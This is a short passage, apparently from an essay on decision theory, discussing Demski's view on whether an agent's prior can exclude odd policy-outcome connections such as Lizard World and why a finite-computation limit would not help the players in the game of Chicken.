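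But the assumption may be false. Nothing rules out Lizard World or a predictor that returns every week because of one coin toss, and an agent whose prior excludes them may be deluded. Demski concedes this for the sake of argument. He suspects the limit might come from the agent instead of the world, since an agent with finite computing power can believe in only finitely many such connections at once. Such a limit wouldn't help the two drivers in Chicken, because each needs to believe in only one connection, between her own policy and what the other driver will do.
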